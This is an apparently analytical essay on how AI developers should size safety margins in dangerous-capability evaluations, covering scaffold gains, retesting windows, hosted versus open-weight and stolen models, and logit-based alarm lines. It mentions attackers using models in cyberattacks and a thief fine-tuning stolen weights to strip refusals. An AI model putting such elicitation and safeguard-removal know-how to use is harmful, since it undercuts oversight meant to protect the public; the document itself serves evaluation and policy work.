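One reply to the concern about false alarms is that crossing a threshold doesn't have to mean a ban. If it only leads to closer monitoring or limits on certain uses, a false alarm may do little harm. It does more harm with an open-weight model, because the main precaution is to withhold the weights, which shuts out researchers and companies that need their own copy. But the developer can still publish the weights after a delay, and can't reverse a release that came too early. This favours caution, provided that the developer reviews the delay and doesn't let it become permanent by default.

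A legal duty to allow for future scaffolds raises a further problem, because people need to know what the law requires before they act. A developer can't design a safeguard against a scaffold that nobody has described. A court that reviews the developer's decision two years later will know which scaffold appeared, and may think it was more predictable than it was.

But a developer can often foresee an improvement without knowing how it will work, as Anthropic did when it expected others to beat its score on SWE-bench Verified. Lawmakers could therefore set a fixed margin for such improvements, or list the events that require a new test, and protect developers who follow those rules in good faith. Developers would then know their duties in advance without having to predict what the next scaffold would look like. The rules would need regular revision because fixed rules can become outdated,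 which is one reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own specific rules on elicitation in 2024.

Critics of AI evaluation also say testers face a dilemma. Testers who use weak scaffolds miss capabilities and create false confidence, but if they build and publish much better ones, they show everyone how to get more out of existing models. The second problem is most serious for dangerous abilities, because companies have less commercial reason to build good scaffolds for them, so a tester's work might add more to public knowledge.

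Testers can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing scores and withholding the scaffold. Outsiders then find it harder to check the result, so a regulator or another trusted team would need private access to the scaffold. For ordinary programming, testers may also contribute little compared with companies. In a 2024 experiment, METR's scaffolds improved GPT-4 far less than OpenAI's training did.

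The dilemma is also an argument for making allowances. Testers have a strong reason to build a dangerous scaffold if the developer has to act only after someone demonstrates one, and less need to if the developer already assumes some improvement from later scaffolds. The developer could estimate how much improvement to assume from harmless tasks or older models, but would have to justify applying that estimate to dangerous abilities.

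### Testing again when better scaffolds appear

The main alternative is to test with today's best scaffold and retest when a better one appears. Developers then measure the effect of a new scaffold instead of guessing it in advance. Davidson and colleagues think that developers may have less need for safety buffers or exhaustive initial testing if they monitor how people use a model and respond to what they find. However, retesting depends on several conditions, and if any of them is not met, a dangerous system could remain in use.

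Someone first has to notice the new scaffold. Developers can follow leaderboards and code repositories, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests. Goemans and colleagues name five benchmarks to watch, including SWE-bench, GAIA and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, along with sites such as GitHub and Reddit. They also recommend sharing threat intelligence, which matters because attackers have no reason to submit their scaffolds to a leaderboard. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 through activity on its own service.

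The developer then needs a trigger, a result that requires a new test. It might promise to retest whenever a public scaffold beats the one in its assessment by 5 points on a chosen benchmark, using the same weights. A low trigger would cause many pointless tests, since repeated runs can differ by several points by chance. A high one might let a series of small improvements pass unnoticed, unless the developer always compares new scaffolds with the one from the original assessment. A gain in programming also may not carry over to biology, and a scaffold for biology may not improve any public benchmark.

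Outside testers need continued access after release, including to versions without the usual refusals. Otherwise only the developer, which could lose revenue from a bad result, decides whether a new scaffold is worth testing. Finally, somebody must have the power to restrict the model. For a hosted model, Davidson and colleagues suggest limits on capabilities, features and how often people can use it. Customers may depend on the service by then, so the developer could face more pressure to keep it running than it would have faced to delay the release.

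Even a good system leaves a period of exposure. If it takes d days to notice a scaffold, t days to retest the model and r days to impose restrictions, people can use the stronger system for:

d + t + r

In a hypothetical case, a developer takes 10 days to notice a scaffold, 28 to test it and 5 to restrict access, so the exposure lasts 43 days. The 28 days correspond to the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The developer could cut the exposure to 15 days by restricting access as soon as it noticed the scaffold and testing afterwards, but this would cause more false alarms.

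Attackers may move faster than either figure. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group exploited a software flaw found by an AI research agent within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did so within seven days. Adopting a new scaffold is a different task from exploiting a known flaw, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests a retest may come too late to prevent the first attacks.

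### Hosted, open-weight and stolen models

Retesting works best for hosted models because the developer can act on the result. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over ten days, warned affected organisations and improved its detection methods, but the group had already broken into several targets. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and might never have detected the campaign.

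This has already happened. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google found a server with a scaffold that could find software vulnerabilities and exploit them without human help. The scaffold was connected to several locally hosted models. A retest by the models' developers might have produced a useful warning, but it couldn't have stopped the operator from using the models.

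The table compares what a developer can do in each case.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Hosted model whose weights someone has stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes, on its own servers | Only through public information | Yes for customers, no for the thief |
| Restrict access | Yes | No, once people have copies | Yes for customers, no for the thief |
| Act on a bad retest | Limit or withdraw the model | Warn people and change later releases | Limit customers' access and warn of the theft |

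If a hosted model's weights are stolen, the main reason for treating it more leniently than an open model no longer applies. The thief can try new scaffolds for as long as the model remains useful, and can also fine-tune it to remove refusals. The danger may be narrower than after an open release, because the thief might keep the weights secret and would still have to pay for computation. If the thief publishes the weights, the danger is the same as after an open release.

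A developer that relies on retesting is therefore also relying on its security. Help Net Security reports that researchers disclosed 212 vulnerabilities in 2026 in software that runs AI models for users. Nearly a quarter came from weaknesses that can let attackers get past firewalls, use up computing resources or extract model checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Attackers are confirmed to have exploited only a handful of AI-related vulnerabilities. The figures cover widely available software such as vLLM and Ollama, so they don't show how well leading developers protect their own models. Still, a developer that can't keep out a capable attacker has reason to make some of the allowance it would make for an open release.

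### Wider proposals from Goemans and colleagues

Goemans and colleagues propose improving model assessments and adding rules for other parts of the AI industry. They want the standard for elicitation to change as methods improve, and to depend on what a particular actor could achieve in a given time. They concede that even then, a developer might not be able to anticipate everything later users could get from a model.

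Developers could fill some of the gaps by working with one another, with outside testers and with governments, which may be able to supply secret data or specialised scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI have already collaborated on evaluations of their models' alignment (how well the models' behaviour fits what people intend). But each government partnership may involve unusual data or equipment, so its results may have little bearing on other users.

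Goemans and colleagues also want researchers to forecast the gap between a model's basic performance and its performance with later enhancements. They consider this most promising for inference compute, where researchers have begun to find regular relationships between the amount of compute used and performance. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, although experiments can measure the effect of particular techniques. Goemans and colleagues admit that forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to base major safety decisions on. This unreliability weakens the case for a precise allowance, but it also makes it hard to justify assuming no improvement at all.

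The most significant change Goemans and colleagues propose is to give some responsibility to companies that build systems on other developers' models. If a programming assistant is much more capable than the model inside it, the company that built the assistant may be in the best position to test it and add safeguards. They think this applies especially to systems for programming, AI research and cybersecurity. The original developer would still assess the model with standard scaffolds, and could help by explaining what its tests covered and where they fell short.

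This duty would partly answer the complaint that developers can't foresee every use, since the company that writes a scaffold knows about it first. It would also fill a gap in the final version of SB 1047, under which writing a scaffold would not have made someone a developer. But regulators would have to find the few important systems among a very large number of ordinary ones. They would also need a common baseline, since a product can look like a major advance over a bare model but no advance over a simple public scaffold. And the duty would do little about groups like GTG-1002, which would not report their scaffolds.

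Other proposals apply to whole companies or to cloud providers, which rent out computing power. A company might have to review any new scaffold that unlocks unexpected abilities before deploying it. Goemans and colleagues warn that company-wide rules can turn into box-ticking, favour established firms and miss open-weight models. Cloud providers could check customers' identities, look for signs of dangerous content or watch for unusual computing patterns. Each method faces legal, technical or commercial barriers, including privacy law. Unusual spending may also be hard to spot, since even AISI's longest cybersecurity runs cost so little that one would hardly stand out on a cloud bill.

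Critics could object that these measures are premature and would create a fragmented set of rules. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of the measures are not ready to use and that some of the obstacles may be impossible to overcome, but they reply that waiting until pre-release testing has clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. That is a good reason to develop the measures now, but not to impose them before anyone has shown that they work.

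For open-weight models, some of the most useful safeguards may be outside the model and its scaffold. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DNA synthesis companies screening orders for dangerous sequences. This screening can stop an attacker who needs the DNA, even if no assessor predicted the scaffold that helped plan the attack.

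## How large should the safety margin be?

No published evidence supports a standard size for the safety margin. Suppose a capability threshold is 50% on some set of tasks. An assessor who allowed for one reported gain from better scaffolds would require safeguards at a recorded score of 42%, while one who allowed for another would require them at 23%. A model that scored 30% would therefore pass or fail depending on which study the assessor used. Testers can measure how much existing scaffolds would improve a model's score, but there is very little evidence about how quickly new scaffolds raise the score of an unchanged model.

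### What the margin has to cover

The margin has to cover two things: the elicitation gap on the day of the test, and the gains that people will make before the developer can test again and act on the result. With open weights, it has to cover gains for as long as the model remains useful to someone who might misuse it. As a formula:

margin = g + r × T

Here g is the elicitation gap, r is the expected gain per year from new scaffolds and cheaper computation, and T is how long the assessment has to last, in years. If a developer retests a hosted model every six months and needs another month to finish the test and impose restrictions, T is about seven months.

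The evidence for g is reasonably good, because testers can run a model in several scaffolds and compare the scores. A developer largely chooses T for a hosted model but has to guess it for an open-weight one. The evidence is weakest for r. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that tracking the rate of improvement over time would help in designing safety buffers, but they left this to future research.

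Multiplying r by T also assumes that gains arrive at a steady pace. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as people combine more enhancements. If so, the formula overstates the gain over a long period. They suggest looking for a ceiling on the total gain, which would be especially useful for open-weight models.

### Why percentage points mislead

The significance of a margin in percentage points depends on where it falls on the scale. A rise from 2% to 7% multiplies the odds of success by nearly four, while a rise from 50% to 55% multiplies them by about 1.2. Subtracting the margin from a low threshold can also give an impossible score. If the threshold is 5% and the margin is 8 points, the developer would have to act at a score of −3%.

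Statisticians often avoid this problem by converting a success rate p into a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 73% about 1, and a score of 27% about −1. Adding one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, and the result always converts back to a score between 0 and 100%.

Suppose the threshold is 50%. Pimpale and colleagues reported scores of 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap of about 1.2 logits. A model that could gain that much would reach the threshold from a recorded score of 23%, so 23% becomes the alarm line, the score at which safeguards apply. Vats and Golev found a difference of only 8 points between scaffolds. Just below the threshold, that is about 0.3 logits, which puts the alarm line at 42%. Safeguards would apply to the model that scored 30% under the first estimate but not the second.

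The table applies the same two margins to other thresholds.

| Threshold | Alarm line with the smaller margin (0.32 logits) | Alarm line with the larger margin (1.2 logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 42% | 23% |
| 90% | 87% | 73% |

Both gains come from programming tasks, not tests of dangerous abilities, so these figures only illustrate the method and don't prescribe a rule.

The larger margin of 1.2 logits also depends on the test using a weak scaffold. About 0.67 of those logits separate Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold from the one Anthropic had already described, and the other 0.54 separate Anthropic's scaffold from the best public result. A tester who had used Anthropic's scaffold would need a margin of only 0.54 logits, which puts the alarm line at 37%. The model that scored 30% in the simple scaffold would score about 45% in Anthropic's if it gained the same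 0.67 logits, so it would still be above the line. The tester would then have measured the gain from Anthropic's scaffold instead of assuming it.

A regulator that set one fixed margin for everyone would therefore reward weak testing. With the alarm line at 37%, a developer that used the simple scaffold would record 30% and pass, while a developer that tested the same model properly would record 45% and fail. To avoid this, the margin g has to be smaller for developers that show they have searched harder for a good scaffold.

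Developers can also build a margin into the definition of a pass. Davidson and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and an evaluation threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A 10% success rate is 2.2 logits below a 50% one, which is a wide margin for a single task but isn't directly comparable with a margin on the average score across many tasks.

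A score of zero can't be converted to logits, even though a model that fails all 50 tasks in a test could have a true success rate of about 6%. Models with the same score also don't necessarily gain the same number of logits from a scaffold. In Google's Naptime scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo improved far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although their initial scores were almost identical.

The safety margin should include a separate allowance for sampling error. If a model solves 15 of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. The upper end exceeds even the 42% alarm line, so the assessor can't be confident that the model's true success rate is below that line without running more tasks.

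### Ways to estimate the gains

The most direct way to estimate g is to compare existing scaffolds. The largest gap Starace found on GAIA, 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, is about 1.4 logits. A tester who used only the worst of the three scaffolds would need a margin that large, but one who tried all three and kept the best score would not. The comparison doesn't measure the gains from scaffolds that haven't been written yet.

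The gap can also vary between models in the same study. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and did lighter work on the rest. A single g would probably give too little margin to the models that got less tuning.

Small flaws in a test's setup can add up to a large gap between a model's measured performance and what it could do. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine settings, such as reasoning, tools and prompts. If a poor choice on each setting preserves 90% of the model's performance and the effects are independent, the test records only 39% of what the model could do. If each preserves 95%, the figure is 63%. In practice the settings interact, so a good choice on one can partly make up for a poor choice on another.

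Leaderboards give some idea of r, but their results vary widely. The Agentless team raised GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Lite at a rate of at least 0.4 logits a year. OpenHands improved on Anthropic's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 1 logit a year, and CodeR improved on SWE-agent at roughly 3. All three rates come from short periods and successful teams, so extending them over a full year probably exaggerates the gain. The 35 releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested suggest a rate close to zero. An assessor could defend almost any value of r in this range, and with open weights the choice would determine the result.

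Davidson and colleagues explain that compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure for agents. Many agent tasks require running code or browsing the web, which no amount of training compute would let a bare model do, so no equivalent exists. The estimates can also be extremely uncertain. On a question-answering benchmark, a more complex agent called LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct. Davidson and colleagues assumed, based on just two models, that ten times the training compute adds 15 points, and estimated a gain of about 400 times. They recommend comparing agent designs with one another instead, but had little data for this in 2023.

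Goemans and colleagues point out that gains from inference compute are easier to predict than gains from scaffolds. A tester can measure a model at several compute budgets, draw a curve and extend it. Scaffolds have no such scale, because each new tool or better way of managing memory is a separate invention whose effect can't be predicted from the last one. Goemans and colleagues consider gains from restricted assets, such as classified data, harder still to predict, because even the present gain is difficult to establish.

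AISI's cybersecurity results show how a compute curve could contribute to r. The 8-point gain from a fivefold increase in budget is roughly 3.4 points per doubling. If the price of running the same model halved every year, an attacker with a fixed amount of money would gain about 3.4 points a year without a better scaffold. The halving rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that the curve continues beyond the budgets AISI tested.

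Experts can consider things that the data leave out, such as a promising scaffold that a laboratory hasn't finished. But there is little evidence of how well they can predict the gains from later scaffolds. Anthropic correctly expected others to beat its score on SWE-bench Verified, but it didn't predict by how much, and regulators would need that figure to set a margin. A developer's own experts may also have an interest in a low estimate. Regulators could ask several experts, including outsiders, to record numerical forecasts before each release, then compare the forecasts with later scores. After a few years, the comparisons would show which experts, if any, were reliable.

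### A forecast made in February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues made one of the few numerical forecasts that distinguish weak from strong elicitation. They first fit a straight line relating a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fit an S-shaped curve relating the Elo rating to a benchmark score. With this curve, the logit of the score rises at a constant rate with the release date.

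They chose this method after testing six on past results from 38 models. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the results of newer ones. The chosen method's typical error for the best models was about 9.5 percentage points. A method that used a summary of other benchmark scores instead of Elo did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for more of the leading models. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

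The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models run in one simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, has only one forecast, which used METR's results. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the human experts.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Gap in logits |
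|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 1.7 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 0.5 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | Not applicable |

They also expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected models in the simple scaffold to take until January 2028 to reach 90%. For RE-Bench, the interval for matching the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help set a margin.

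The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified looks somewhat too optimistic. *Frontier Lag* cites a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, averaged over 25 trials, which is about 6 points below the forecast for January. But that gap is within the method's typical error, and another system may have scored higher. The score also doesn't contradict the 90% forecast, whose interval doesn't end for almost another year.

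The predicted gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds has proved less accurate. Liu and Han found almost no average difference between Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent on recent models. The 50-message limit in Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold may explain part of the larger gap they predicted. An assessor who relied on their gap of 1.7 logits would have set the alarm line for a 50% threshold at 15%, which is probably far too low for newer models on these tasks. Results from one benchmark can't show whether the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts were more accurate.

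Even an accurate forecast of this kind wouldn't supply r. The method predicts how new models will perform, so its upward trend includes gains from better training. To set the margin, an assessor needs to know how much an old model will gain while its weights stay the same. The gap between the low and high forecasts is more relevant, but it estimates g rather than r.

### How far published research lags behind

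Another problem for regulators who want to estimate these terms from published research is that papers usually test models weaker than the best available. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when the tests took place, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

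The gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication when a paper gave none. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

These points can't go into the margin formula because they measure the gap between an older model and a newer one, whereas a capability assessment tests the new model itself. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say whether a paper's conclusion would change with a better model or scaffold.

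The audit's findings on disclosure matter more for the margin. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 4,766 papers. Among those that tested models able to use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model was given any. Just 1.2% of the papers they could check disclosed every relevant setting. A regulator can't estimate an elicitation gap from a study that doesn't describe its elicitation, so the published record, though large, is of limited use for setting g. Regulators would learn more by requiring developers to keep full records of their own tests and retesting some older models every year.

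### The costs of a wrong margin

If the margin is too small, a developer may release a model that later becomes dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a new technique could then reveal that the model lacked sufficient safeguards. But a test with too large a margin is uninformative. For example, a margin of 3 logits lowers the alarm line from 50% to below 5%. If every new model scores above that, the developer knows the result before running the test and has no reason to run it well.

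*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also says that putting more effort into elicitation than a likely attacker would is probably too conservative. It treats the right amount of effort as an open question, because there will always be some way to improve a model's score. METR likewise designed its example protocol to avoid excessive caution.

The right balance depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of restricting a model needlessly and M the cost of missing a dangerous one. Restrictions are worthwhile if the chance that the model will cross the threshold is greater than:

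F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance of a crossing exceeds 20%, so the margin should be large enough that later gains would exceed it only 20% of the time. If a missed crossing is 99 times as bad, both figures fall to 1%.

Severe harms call for a wider margin, but the evidence for setting one is weakest there. A few dozen past cases might give a rough idea of the gain that one model in five exceeds. Estimating the gain that only one in a hundred exceeds would take hundreds of cases, and nobody has collected that many. Much of the margin for mass-casualty weapons will therefore come from judgement, even if it is calculated with a formula that looks precise.

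The next table shows how the alarm line for a 50% threshold could vary. It assumes an elicitation gap of 0.3 logits and later gains of 0.4 logits a year for moderate harm and a more cautious 0.8 for severe harm. All these values are invented, although 0.4 is close to the Agentless team's rate of improvement.

| Release and time to cover | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, three months | 40% | 38% |
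| Hosted, six months | 38% | 33% |
| Open weights, three years | 18% | 6% |

For a hosted model, halving the retest interval moves the line by only 2 to 5 points. In three of the four hosted cases, most of the margin comes from g, so better elicitation could reduce it the most. The exception is severe harm with a six-month interval, where later gains account for 0.4 of the 0.7 logits. For an open-weight model, most of the margin comes from r × T. The developer can't shorten T after release, and a small error in r has a large effect over three years. If someone might steal a hosted model's weights, its margin should fall between the hosted and open-weight margins, depending on how likely the theft is.

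An alarm line of 6% might block the release of almost every capable open-weight model, which again makes it a test that everyone fails. A developer could respond by offering the model as a hosted service first, while outside testers try new scaffolds on the same weights and measure how quickly the score rises. If the score barely rose in a year, the developer would have grounds to use a smaller r before publishing the weights. If it rose quickly, the developer could keep the weights private and continue to host the model.

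Developers also need a way to revise the margin. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. The review gave the company 25% for explaining how it accounts for later enhancements, and asked which enhancements and forecasts the buffer was based on. Without those details, an outsider can't tell when progress has made the buffer too small.
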